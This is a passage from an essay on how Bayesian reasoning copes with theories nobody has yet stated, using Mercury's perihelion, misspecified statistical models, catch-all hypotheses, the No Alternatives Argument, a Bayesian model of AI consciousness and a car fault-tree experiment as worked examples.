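24π³*a*² ÷ (*T*²*c*²(1 − *e*²)).

Here *a* is half the length of the ellipse, *T* is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, *e* measures how elongated the ellipse is, and *c* is the speed of light. The result is in radians. For Mercury it is about 0.103″ per orbit, or 43″ per century. The figures Einstein used left 45″ ± 5″ per century unexplained. Hall had chosen his exponent to fit the observations, whereas Einstein's formula contained nothing he could adjust.

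The evidence was less clear for other planets. Astronomers had reported unexplained advances of 11″ for the Earth and 9″ for Mars, whereas Einstein's formula gave 4″ and 1″. Einstein replied that those orbits are too nearly circular for anyone to measure the effect reliably. Hall's law fit the figure for Mars better than Einstein's formula did.

Later calculations have not supported the Vulcan hypothesis. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) concludes that a planet with one seventeenth of Mercury's mass, on a realistic orbit, could not produce the observed motion of Mercury's perihelion.

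### Scoring the rivals

Suppose an astronomer in 1900 uses Bayes' rule to settle the question. The evidence is the surplus motion, the failed searches for Vulcan, the round Sun and the motions of the other planets. The astronomer lists four explanations and gives Hall's law a low prior because, like Le Verrier, they regard changing the law of gravity as a last resort. The probabilities in this example are invented.

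| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet or asteroids | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Dust near the Sun | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Flattened Sun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Hall's exponent | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.020 | 1.00 |

The posteriors add up to one, so the astronomer is certain that one of the four explanations is right and considers Hall's the most probable, but all four are wrong. Hall was more cautious than this astronomer when he wrote that no explanation remained.

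Now suppose that general relativity had been available. The astronomer gives it a prior of 0.04 and multiplies the other priors by 0.96 so that the total is still 1. Its likelihood is high, say 0.72, because it predicts the surplus exactly and is consistent with the Sun being round and Vulcan not existing.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
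| Planet or asteroids | 0.480 | 0.01 | 0.0048 | 0.10 |
| Dust near the Sun | 0.240 | 0.02 | 0.0048 | 0.10 |
| Flattened Sun | 0.192 | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.04 |
| Hall's exponent | 0.048 | 0.16 | 0.0077 | 0.16 |
| General relativity | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.0288 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.0480 | 1.00 |

General relativity starts with the lowest prior and ends with 60 per cent. No observation has changed between the two tables.

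### How far off the probabilities are

Every listed explanation in the first table has 2.5 times the posterior it has in the second. This follows from a general rule. Let *W* be the sum of prior times likelihood for all the listed theories, and *U* the same sum for the missing ones. For one listed theory, call the product *w*. Its posterior is then

- *w* ÷ *W* if the calculation includes only the listed theories, and
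- *w* ÷ (*W* + *U*) if it includes all of them.

The posterior of the missing theories should be *m* = *U* ÷ (*W* + *U*), so 1 − *m* = *W* ÷ (*W* + *U*). Dividing a listed theory's posterior when the missing theories are left out by its posterior when they are included gives (*W* + *U*) ÷ *W*. Leaving them out therefore inflates the probability of every listed theory by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *m*). In the Mercury example *m* is 0.6, so the factor is 2.5. It would be about 1.01 if *m* were 0.01, and 10 if *m* were 0.9.

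The factor is the same for every listed theory, so the ratios between them stay correct. Hall's exponent is 1.6 times as probable as a planet in both tables. The arithmetic therefore supports van Fraassen's sceptic, who trusts scientists' ranking of their theories but not their belief in the top-ranked one. An astronomer can safely use the first table to decide which of the four explanations to investigate first, but not to judge whether Hall's law is true.

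The rule assumes that learning of the new theory leaves the astronomer's opinion of the old ones otherwise unchanged. But a new theory may change how people interpret the evidence, and then the ratios can change.

Predictions go wrong in a different way. Let *L* be the probability that the listed theories, averaged by their posteriors, give to some event, and let *M* be the average for the missing theories. The correct prediction is (1 − *m*)*L* + *mM*. Someone who knows only the listed theories predicts *L*, so the error is

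*L* − [(1 − *m*)*L* + *mM*] = *m*(*L* − *M*).

The error is the missing theories' share of the posterior multiplied by the difference between their predictions and those of the listed theories. If both groups give an event the same probability, the error is zero however large *m* is. All the theories in the Mercury example, once adjusted to fit the 43″, predict nearly the same position for Mercury next year, so the astronomer with the incomplete list can still predict it well.

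Einstein's 1915 paper also predicted that light grazing the Sun should bend by 1.7″. Suppose the listed theories give a 1 per cent chance that observers will measure a bend of more than 1.5″, and general relativity gives 95 per cent. With *m* at 0.6, the correct probability of that result is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.95, or about 57 per cent, but the astronomer with the short list predicts it with a probability of only 1 per cent.

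Because probabilities lie between zero and one, the error can never exceed *m*, but even a small error can matter when the event is rare and harmful. Suppose *m* is 0.02, and the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent under the listed theories and 50 per cent under the missing ones. The correct figure is then about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the figure from the listed theories alone. A guardrail that relied on the listed theories and blocked anything above 1 per cent would wrongly allow the action.

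Neither formula helps anyone find *m*, because *U* depends on theories nobody has stated. Choosing a value for it, or for the catch-all hypothesis, is a separate problem.

### What happens as data accumulate

When the true theory is not on the list, more evidence usually makes people surer of a wrong one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone considers only two hypotheses, with equal priors, that it is fair and that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the fair-coin hypothesis has a likelihood about 4,700 times that of its rival, and so a posterior of 99.98 per cent. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the odds in favour of the fair-coin hypothesis are more than 10³⁶ to one, even though it is false.

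The fair coin wins because it is the closer of the two hypotheses to the truth. Statisticians measure this closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible outcome, they take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability the hypothesis gives, and then average over the outcomes in the proportions in which they really occur. For the fair coin the divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020,

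and for the 80 per cent coin it is about 0.105. The difference, 0.085, is the average amount by which each toss raises the logarithm of the odds. In other words, the odds on the fair coin grow by about 9 per cent per toss, compounded, and nothing stops the growth.

When the true distribution is not on the list, the posterior gathers around the listed distribution with the smallest divergence from it. R. H. Berk studied this behaviour in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a much more general version in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Their theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near this closest distribution, and it limits how complex the set of listed distributions may be.

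If an astronomer had considered only Hall's law, with the exponent left open, better observations would likewise have given a more precise value for a number that does not describe how gravity works. Measuring Mercury's motion to within 5″ fixes the exponent's excess over 2 to within about 12 per cent, and measuring it to within 0.5″ fixes the excess to within about 1 per cent.

Berk also found that the posterior need not settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but the two listed hypotheses are 40 and 60 per cent heads. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on the second by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on the lead of heads over tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 either way is ordinary, and it gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one. If the tosses continue, the lead will eventually change sides, and the observer will become just as sure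 of the other hypothesis.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts a wrong model with a badly chosen prior. In ordinary models with a fixed number of unknowns, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a wrong model. A wrong model also makes the stated margins of error unreliable. A 95 per cent interval contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated studies when the model is correct and data are plentiful, but when the model is wrong, the interval can be too narrow or too wide even for the listed value closest to the truth.

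The closest listed theory may still be good enough for a particular purpose. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who wrongly assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed can still fit the right curve. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, observe that the resulting error in estimates of the quantities scientists care about can range from none to severe.

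### When the best listed theory loses

In some cases the posterior does not even concentrate on the closest theory on the list. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulate an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, they pick a position *x* at random between −1 and 1 and record a value *y* that is random noise around zero. On tails, they record *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.

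The right curve through these points is a flat line at zero. The Bayesian calculation compares polynomials ranging from a flat line to curves with 50 terms. In every model on the list, the noise is equally large everywhere, which is false because half the points have no noise. Still, the flat line has a substantial prior and is the closest model on the list to the truth.

As the sample grew, the posterior moved from the flat line to more and more complicated curves, which predicted new points badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the noise really was equal everywhere, the standard method worked very well.

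This happens because a Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of many listed models, and the average can behave unlike any one of them. Roughly, many wiggly curves that all pass near zero at *x* = 0 but spread out elsewhere together imitate data whose noise varies with *x*. Their mixture therefore gives the recorded data a higher probability than the flat line does, and Bayes' rule raises the weight of those curves even though they are poor estimates of *y*.

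The reassuring theorems require stricter conditions when the model is wrong than when it is correct, and Grünwald and van Ommen's example does not meet them. They say that further study is needed to find out whether the same thing happens with real data, so it would be a mistake to assume that most Bayesian analyses fail this way. But the example shows that someone who accepts that the true theory is missing cannot count on Bayes' rule to pick the best theory on the list.

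They propose raising each likelihood to a power smaller than one, which they call the learning rate, and estimating a suitable power from the data. In one of their simulations it was about 0.4, and the predictions became good again. A learning rate below one makes the posterior respond more slowly to evidence. In the biased-coin example, a rate of 0.4 would cut the odds on the false fair-coin hypothesis after 100 tosses from 4,700:1 to about 29:1. But if the rate stayed fixed, more tosses would still bring near-certainty. The method can reduce overconfidence and give the best listed theory the most weight again, but it cannot add general relativity to a list that contains only planets, dust and exponents.

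### Checking a theory without a rival

Bayes' rule compares the listed theories only with each other. The statistician George Box, known for the remark that all models are wrong, argued in 1980 that analysts should also compare them with the data directly. Gelman and Shalizi, who follow Box and another statistician, Donald Rubin, describe how:

1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many new data sets of the same size.
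3. Choose some feature of the data, such as the number of heads, and see whether the real data look like the simulated ones in that respect.

After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, the posterior put almost all the probability on the coin being fair. A fair coin produces at least that many heads less than once in a billion trials. The check therefore shows that the hypothesis is wrong, even if nobody has suggested that the true figure is 60 per cent.

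Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's work on American state legislatures. Gelman and a colleague wanted to know how redrawing electoral districts affects bias towards one party. They began with the usual model, which assumes that redrawing shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. When they plotted the data, the model did not fit, because the old bias predicted the new one much better in states that had kept their districts. They then tried a model that allowed for this difference, and concluded instead that redrawing had mainly reduced bias, whichever party it had favoured. They found the misfit without comparing the two models' posteriors, because they had only the first model when they made the check.

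Mercury's orbit was a misfit of the same kind. Newcomb multiplied the unexplained part of the orbit's rotation by the orbit's eccentricity and got 8.48″ with an error of 0.43″, so the discrepancy was almost twenty times the error. Gelman and Shalizi list it among the problems that made clear, before relativity, that something in Newtonian physics would have to change.

However, as Duhem warned, a failed check does not show what has to change. Uranus and Mercury both strayed from their predicted paths, but the explanation for Uranus was an unknown planet, while Mercury required a new theory of gravity. Scientists also don't always drop a theory when it fails a check. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from a draft of general relativity and got 18″ instead of 43″. Einstein kept quiet about the result and worked on the draft for two more years. Janssen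 and Renn think this was rational, because the shortfall was disappointing but hardly refuted the theory.

Gelman and Shalizi advise against treating a posterior as the probability that a model is true, which is a wider conclusion than most Bayesians accept. Their reason is that, in their experience, however many models they think of, "there are always others which had not occurred to us". They use Bayes' rule to work out what a model implies, check the implications, and expand the model where it fails. This approach is close to Stanford's instrumentalism, and it avoids the inflated probabilities because it doesn't claim that the list is complete. But it doesn't help someone who has to know how likely a theory is to be true.

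Model checking also cannot show whether the accepted theory has serious rivals, and this limit matters more for Stanford's argument. The check measures how often the accepted theory would produce data at least as unusual as the real data, judged by a chosen feature. It does not use the predictions of other theories, so if the data look typical of what the accepted theory produces, the theory passes regardless of how many serious rivals it has.

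If astronomers could measure Mercury's surplus motion only to within 50″ per century, their observations would be unsurprising under either Newton's theory, which predicts no surplus, or general relativity, which predicts 43″. Newton's theory would pass a check against the data, and the astronomers would have no sign that a rival fitted equally well. With an error of 5″, Newton's theory would clearly fail. Such a check can therefore reveal a problem with a theory once the data begin to favour an unknown rival. But when scientists accept a theory, the evidence does not yet favour the kind of rival Stanford describes, so a check would reveal little or nothing.

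Statisticians can also use sensitivity analysis, varying their assumptions slightly to see whether the conclusions change. Jewson notes that they informally try alternatives "that immediately come to mind", or more formally examine a range of departures from the original model. Hall's change to the exponent in Newton's law was such a departure. General relativity makes nearly the same predictions as Newton's law for most of the solar system, but nobody would have reached its account of gravity by adjusting a number in that law.

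A long record of passed checks still provides some evidence. Gelman and Shalizi adopt the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a theory would probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant way. Passing such a test is good evidence against that error. But judging a test's severity requires some idea of what the data would look like if the error were present. In 1850 an astronomer could work out how strongly the planets' motions counted against an exponent of 2.1 in the law of gravity, but not how strongly they counted against a theory of curved space and time that nobody had yet written down.

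## Setting probability aside for theories nobody has stated

The obvious remedy for an incomplete list of theories is to add a catch-all hypothesis and give it a share of the prior probability. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only when they cover every possibility, so anyone assigning them to hypotheses must first list every hypothesis that might explain the data, which nobody can do. Savage, a leading Bayesian, answered that "something else" always completes the list. He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague, but he thought the prior probability of "something else" was usually very small.

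Philosophers of science have since challenged both parts of Savage's answer. Some think the prior should be large, and some think the vagueness makes the calculation impossible.

### The missing likelihood

Suppose a doctor has ruled out every known disease except influenza and typhoid as the explanation for a patient's unusual blood result. The doctor assigns a prior probability of 0.6 to influenza, 0.2 to typhoid, and the remaining 0.2 to the catch-all, which here is a disease nobody has yet described. If 2 per cent of influenza patients and 12 per cent of typhoid patients have this result, prior times likelihood is 0.012 for influenza and 0.024 for typhoid.

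For the catch-all, the doctor needs *L*, the probability of this blood result in a patient with an undescribed disease. The posterior probability of typhoid is 0.024 ÷ (0.036 + 0.2*L*), which changes with *L* as follows.

| *L* | Influenza | Typhoid | Undescribed disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.12 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| 1.00 | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Typhoid is either the leading explanation or an unlikely one, depending on *L*, which the doctor has no way to find. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), called this likelihood utterly intractable. The catch-all consists of every hypothesis that nobody has thought of or takes seriously. These range from hypotheses that would make the evidence certain to ones that would make it impossible, and *L* is an average over all of them. Salmon wrote that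 estimating it would be "an attempt to guess the future history of science".

Keeping the reserve small, as Savage suggested, does not always avoid the problem. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examine the assumption that someone who knows roughly how probable a theory's rivals are also knows roughly how probable they make the evidence. That assumption is dangerous when the evidence is improbable under every stated theory. Suppose the doctor reserves only 1 per cent for an undescribed disease, but the blood result is a hundred times rarer in both known diseases than in the first example. If half the patients with the undescribed disease would show that result, the probability of the undescribed disease after the test is about 92 per cent.

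### Shimony, Salmon and Earman

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony, in *Vindication*, defends what he calls the tempering condition, which says that scientists should give every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough for it to have a chance of acceptance once the evidence is in. By a serious proposal he means, roughly, one made in circumstances that have led to good guesses before. According to Salmon, Shimony also holds that experience has taught scientists that the successful theory is often one nobody had conceived of at the time, so the stated hypotheses should have fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one.

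If the doctor follows this advice, the priors might be 0.3 for influenza, 0.1 for typhoid and 0.6 for the catch-all. Typhoid's posterior is then 40 per cent if *L* is 0.02 and 2 per cent if *L* is 1, a twentyfold difference. With the smaller reserve, the posteriors were 60 and 10 per cent, a sixfold difference. A large reserve fits the history Stanford describes better, but it makes the posterior depend even more on *L*, which nobody knows. Shimony himself advised against putting an exact figure on the reserve.

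Because a missing theory leaves the ratios between the stated ones unchanged, Salmon proposes comparing stated theories only with each other and no longer asking how probable any one of them is. For two theories T₁ and T₂,

P(T₁ given E) ÷ P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) ÷ P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) ÷ P(E given T₂)].

P(E) cancels out, and so does *L*. The doctor initially thinks influenza is three times as probable as typhoid. The blood result is six times as probable with typhoid as with influenza, so typhoid becomes twice as probable as influenza.

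Salmon accepts that this gives only comparisons. He agrees with Thomas Kuhn that scientists never assess a theory in isolation, because they give up an old theory only when they have a new one to replace it. But the doctor may need more than a comparison. If treating typhoid is risky, it may be right to treat a patient who has a 60 per cent chance of having it and wrong to treat one who has a 2 per cent chance, even if typhoid is twice as probable as influenza in both cases.

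The ratio leaves out the catch-all, and one of Salmon's own examples shows why that matters. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster reported on the state of optics. He had discovered that some gases absorb very precise colours from sunlight, leaving dark lines in its spectrum. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain why a gas would block one colour and let through another that was almost identical. Salmon observes that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at this point. A physicist who calculated only the ratio between the wave and particle theories would not have noticed this.

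The philosopher John Earman compared the probability reserved for the catch-all to a well from which each new theory draws its prior, leaving the priors of the old theories unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes its own hypothesis and leaves a smaller catch-all. Suppose researchers describe a new infection that produces the doctor's blood result in 60 per cent of patients. The doctor takes 0.05 from the reserve of 0.2 as its prior. Multiplying that prior by the likelihood of 0.6 gives 0.03, so the new infection is 1.25 times as probable as typhoid.

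Earman was not satisfied with this account. If each new theory takes a quarter of what is left in the reserve, the first gets 0.05 but the eleventh gets less than 0.003, only because it came later. He also doubted that drawing on a reserve describes scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory can change what scientists think of all the old ones.

### Perrin's test of the atomic hypothesis

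None of these proposals gives a value for *L*. The philosopher Sherri Roush argued in 2005 that scientists can sometimes avoid the difficulty by testing a theory directly against its negation. Her main example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the constant, irregular movement of tiny grains in a liquid. *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* (2024) treats Perrin's work as the most iconic case in the debate over realism and notes that philosophers still disagree about how strong his evidence was.

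Perrin was testing a theory by Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski that the liquid's molecules cause the motion by constantly striking the grains from all sides. If so, a grain should follow a random walk, in which each movement is independent of the one before. Its typical distance from its starting point would then grow with the square root of time, so it would get about twice as far in four minutes as in one, whereas a steady current would carry it four times as far. Perrin tracked grains under a microscope and found the pattern the theory predicted. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, says Perrin provided the long-sought evidence for the molecular theory.

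Roush takes the atomic hypothesis to make only a modest claim, that matter contains separate, randomly moving particles too small to see. She argues that this version left only two possibilities, and that Perrin's results were probable if it was true and improbable if it was false.

Some questions do divide in two like this, such as whether a coin lands heads more than half the time. The answer "no" covers infinitely many hypotheses, one for each chance of heads from zero to 50 per cent. A fair coin almost never produces 600 or more heads in 1,000 tosses, and that result is even less probable under the other hypotheses. The highest likelihood among them all is therefore tiny, and it sets an upper limit on *L*. The calculation requires only that limit, so a statistician does not have to decide how probable each hypothesis is. The limit depends on assuming that the tosses are independent, so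 the two answers cover every possibility only within a particular model of coin tossing.

Perrin could set a limit of this kind for the claim that the grains follow a random walk, at least against departures large enough to detect. It is much harder to set one for the claim that molecules cause the walk. The negation of that claim includes every theory in which something else pushes the grains at random, and one of them might make Perrin's measurements just as probable.

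In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, Stanford (2009) agrees with Roush that unconceived alternatives are the most serious challenge to realism, but denies that Perrin overcame it. He argues that his own historical evidence undermines Roush's strategy, and that scientists will rarely if ever be able to state and test an exhaustive set of hypotheses about fundamental matters.

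Stanford seems right about the logic of the case in 1910, since nobody could then show that all non-atomic theories made Perrin's results improbable. But Roush's modest hypothesis has lasted, and later instruments have provided better evidence for it than Perrin had. The drawback of her strategy is that weaker hypotheses, though easier to test against their negations, give realists less to believe.

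### Failure to find a rival as evidence

Another way to judge the catch-all is by how hard scientists have looked for alternatives. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failure to find a rival can raise the probability of a theory. They have in mind fields where scientists cannot test theories directly, such as string theory, an attempt to unify the forces of physics. They also cite the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles have mass. From the 1980s, before any experiment had detected its particle, many physicists trusted the mechanism because nothing else seemed able to account for the data.

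Their proof uses four variables:

- *T*: whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.
- *F*: whether scientists have failed to find an alternative that meets the theoretical requirements, explains the data and predicts the outcomes of certain experiments.
- *Y*: how many such alternatives there are.
- *D*: how difficult the problem is, given the scientists' abilities and resources.

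*F* cannot bear on *T* directly, since the theory makes no predictions about what scientists will manage to think of. The connection runs through *Y*. If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be the right one. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. For anyone who knows how many alternatives there are, learning that scientists have found none makes no difference to the probability of *T*.
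2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that both have some probability, the smaller one makes both failure and the theory's adequacy strictly more likely.

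Let *y*ᵢ be the probability that there are *i* alternatives and *d*ⱼ the probability that the difficulty is *j*. Let *t*ᵢ be the probability that the theory is adequate if there are *i* alternatives, and *f*ᵢⱼ the probability of failure if there are *i* alternatives and the difficulty is *j*. Failure supports the theory if the two occur together more often than they would by chance, which means that P(*T* and *F*) is greater than P(*T*) × P(*F*). The key step is to rewrite the difference between them as half the sum, over every *i*, *k* and *j*, of

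*d*ⱼ × *y*ᵢ × *y*ₖ × (*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ) × (*f*ᵢⱼ − *f*ₖⱼ).

Neither bracket can be negative when *i* is smaller than *k*, and neither can be positive when *i* is larger, so their product is never negative. The fifth assumption ensures that at least one term is positive. The sum is therefore positive, which means that failure raises the probability of the theory. A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided they are not certain of it.

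Suppose a theory is equally likely to have one alternative or nine. Its chance of being adequate is 50 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, which averages 30 per cent. Scientists fail to find an alternative 80 per cent of the time if there is one and 20 per cent of the time if there are nine. After they fail, the probability that there is only one alternative rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the theory's probability of being adequate rises from 30 to 42 per cent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10).

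Dawid and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that scientists may fail to find an alternative because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the failure rates are those just given. If it is hard, scientists fail 100 per cent of the time when there is one alternative and 98 per cent of the time when there are nine. Their failure then raises the probability of the theory only from 30 to 34 per cent, but it raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 66 per cent.

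Stanford's histories bear on the size of the bracket (*f*ᵢⱼ − *f*ₖⱼ). If scientists working on fundamental theories usually miss rivals even when there are many, their chance of finding none is nearly the same whatever the number. The bracket is then close to zero, and their failure to find a rival gives the theory almost no support. Physicists failed to find a rival to Newton's mechanics for more than two centuries, though at least one existed. Dellsén likewise argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that a theory's chance of having unconceived rivals depends on social and historical facts, such as how scientists organise their communities.

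Another objection, from Philippe van Basshuysen, is that the proof begs the question, because it cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept that something other than observations of a theory's subject can support the theory. Tushar Menon argues that the support is significant only for someone with implausible priors about the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that a successful research field justifies the priors the argument needs.

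The priors matter. If having nine alternatives were nine times as probable as having one, failure to find an alternative would raise the theory's probability from 14 to 22 per cent in the original example, and the theory would still probably be wrong. Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the priors from similar theories. If physicists working in the same tradition have often made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives in those earlier cases and may be few in the new one. This argument depends on how similar the cases are, and many of the theories in Stanford's histories also came from successful traditions.

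### Changing beliefs when a new theory appears

Bayes' rule covers learning new evidence but not thinking of a new theory. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the second case, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Under their rule, people who become aware of a new possibility should take probability for it from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between the old ones stay the same. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary learning, where evidence rules out a possibility and its probability passes to the others in proportion.

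Before the doctor hears of the new infection, the probabilities among the stated diseases are 33 per cent for influenza and 67 per cent for typhoid. With Earman's prior of 0.05 for the new infection, the probabilities become 18 per cent for influenza, 36 per cent for typhoid and 45 per cent for the new infection. Typhoid is still twice as probable as influenza.

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn reach the same rule by a different method, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They include a catch-all but give it no numerical prior or likelihood. In the "vocal" version, they write symbols in place of the missing numbers. In the "silent" version, every probability is conditional on the truth being among the stated theories. The doctor would say only that the patient has a 67 per cent chance of having typhoid if the disease is one of these two.

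Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for ordinary work and the vocal one for when a new theory arrives. The doctor then gives the new infection a prior as if it had been on the list from the start, and calculates how well the existing blood result supports it. This helps with the puzzle of old evidence. Physicists had known about Mercury's surplus motion for decades when Einstein explained it, so strict Bayesians, who had already taken it into account, could not count it as new support for general relativity. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method lets Bayesians go back and count it as support.

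Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method yields only conditional beliefs. The method avoids Earman's problem of a shrinking reserve because it gives the reserve no numerical value to use up. But it leaves the doctor who has to decide on treatment in the same position as Salmon's ratios do.

Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, also philosophers, deny that the ratios should always stay the same. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. You had not thought of that, and it makes an affair less probable *relative to* their being just good friends. A surprise party would explain what you saw, and it fits better with their being just good friends than with their having an affair.

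Suppose the doctor similarly thinks of a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory swapped the patient's sample with one from a ward where half the patients have this blood result. The probability of the result is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.068, if the patient has influenza, and 0.158 by the same calculation for typhoid. Multiplying by the priors of 0.6 and 0.2 gives 0.041 and 0.032. Influenza is now more probable than typhoid, although typhoid was twice as probable before the doctor considered a swap. The ratio rule works when a new idea only adds a disease to the list, but fails when it changes how probable the evidence is under the diseases already listed.

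Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule fixes the new ratios, so people have to judge how the new possibility bears on the old ones. Their alternative is that people who expect to think of new possibilities later should keep a catch-all and bring their present beliefs into line with what they expect to believe afterwards. If the doctor thinks there is an even chance that a new infection will turn up and reduce the probability of typhoid from 67 to 36 per cent, that probability should already be about 52 per cent. A doctor might estimate the chance of a new infection from how earlier puzzling cases turned out. For a fundamental theory in physics there are few similar cases, and Salmon's complaint about guessing the future of science applies again.

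### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether to include a catch-all when they built a Bayesian model to assess the evidence that AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have subjective experiences. They published the model in January in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, and The Economist used an updated version that August.

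The model starts from 13 "stances", which include scientific theories of consciousness and less formal views, such as the view that consciousness depends on resemblance to living things. Each stance emphasizes some of 20 general features, such as intelligence or having a model of oneself. Experts judge whether a system has each of 206 specific indicators of these features. The model calculates the probability that the system is conscious under each stance and averages the results, weighting each stance by how plausible a separate group of 13 experts found it.

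Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, but not decisively. They put the likelihood ratio at 0.433, which would lower a 50 per cent probability of consciousness to about 30 per cent. The evidence against consciousness was much stronger for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The evidence favoured consciousness in chickens and strongly favoured it in humans.

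The weighted average treats the 13 stances as if they covered every possibility, but Shiller and colleagues say the list is incomplete. Some of the missing views are already known, such as panpsychism, on which consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. Others may be theories that nobody has developed yet, a possibility the researchers find more troubling. They considered reserving some weight for an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it because they did not know what prior to give it or what it would predict about the systems they were studying.

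The second problem is another form of the missing *L*. Suppose the stated stances average 10 per cent for some system, and Theory X gets a weight of 20 per cent. The stated stances then contribute 8 points, and Theory X adds between 0 and 20, depending on what it implies about the system, so the total could be anywhere from 8 to 28 per cent. That range represents the uncertainty better than a single figure of 10 per cent, but it still depends on the 20 per cent weight, which has no clear basis.

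Shiller and colleagues also argue that the general stances may cover many unknown theories. Even if consciousness does not require biology, resemblance to animals may be the best available evidence that a system has whatever consciousness does require. This is reasonable for chickens, whose brains and evolutionary history overlap with ours. It is less helpful for a computer program. An unknown theory might tie consciousness to something that living brains and programs share, or to something that only brains have, and a general comparison with biology cannot show which.

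In a footnote they also suggest generating a random Theory X each time the model runs, by picking some of the features and deciding at random how much each one matters. The average over many runs would at least show how far the result depends on the particular stances they chose. But every random theory would draw on the same 20 features, so none could make consciousness depend on something outside that list.

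## Experiments on the explanations people fail to think of

Psychologists can check, on small problems, whether people reserve the right amount of probability for answers missing from a list. They choose a question whose possible answers they already know, then either hide some of the answers or ask people to list them from memory, and compare people's confidence in the list with what it leaves out. Nobody can make the same check on a scientist's allowance for unstated theories, because nobody knows what those theories are.

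### A car that will not start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system might fail. The failure is at the top, and its possible causes branch out below. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on fault trees in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives its main figures.

Their tree showed why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and 93 college students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All three groups were told that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems" on the shorter trees, so that branch's share should have grown by the amount the first group gave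 to the missing branches.

| Share of failures (%) | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
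| *Correct figure for all other problems* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

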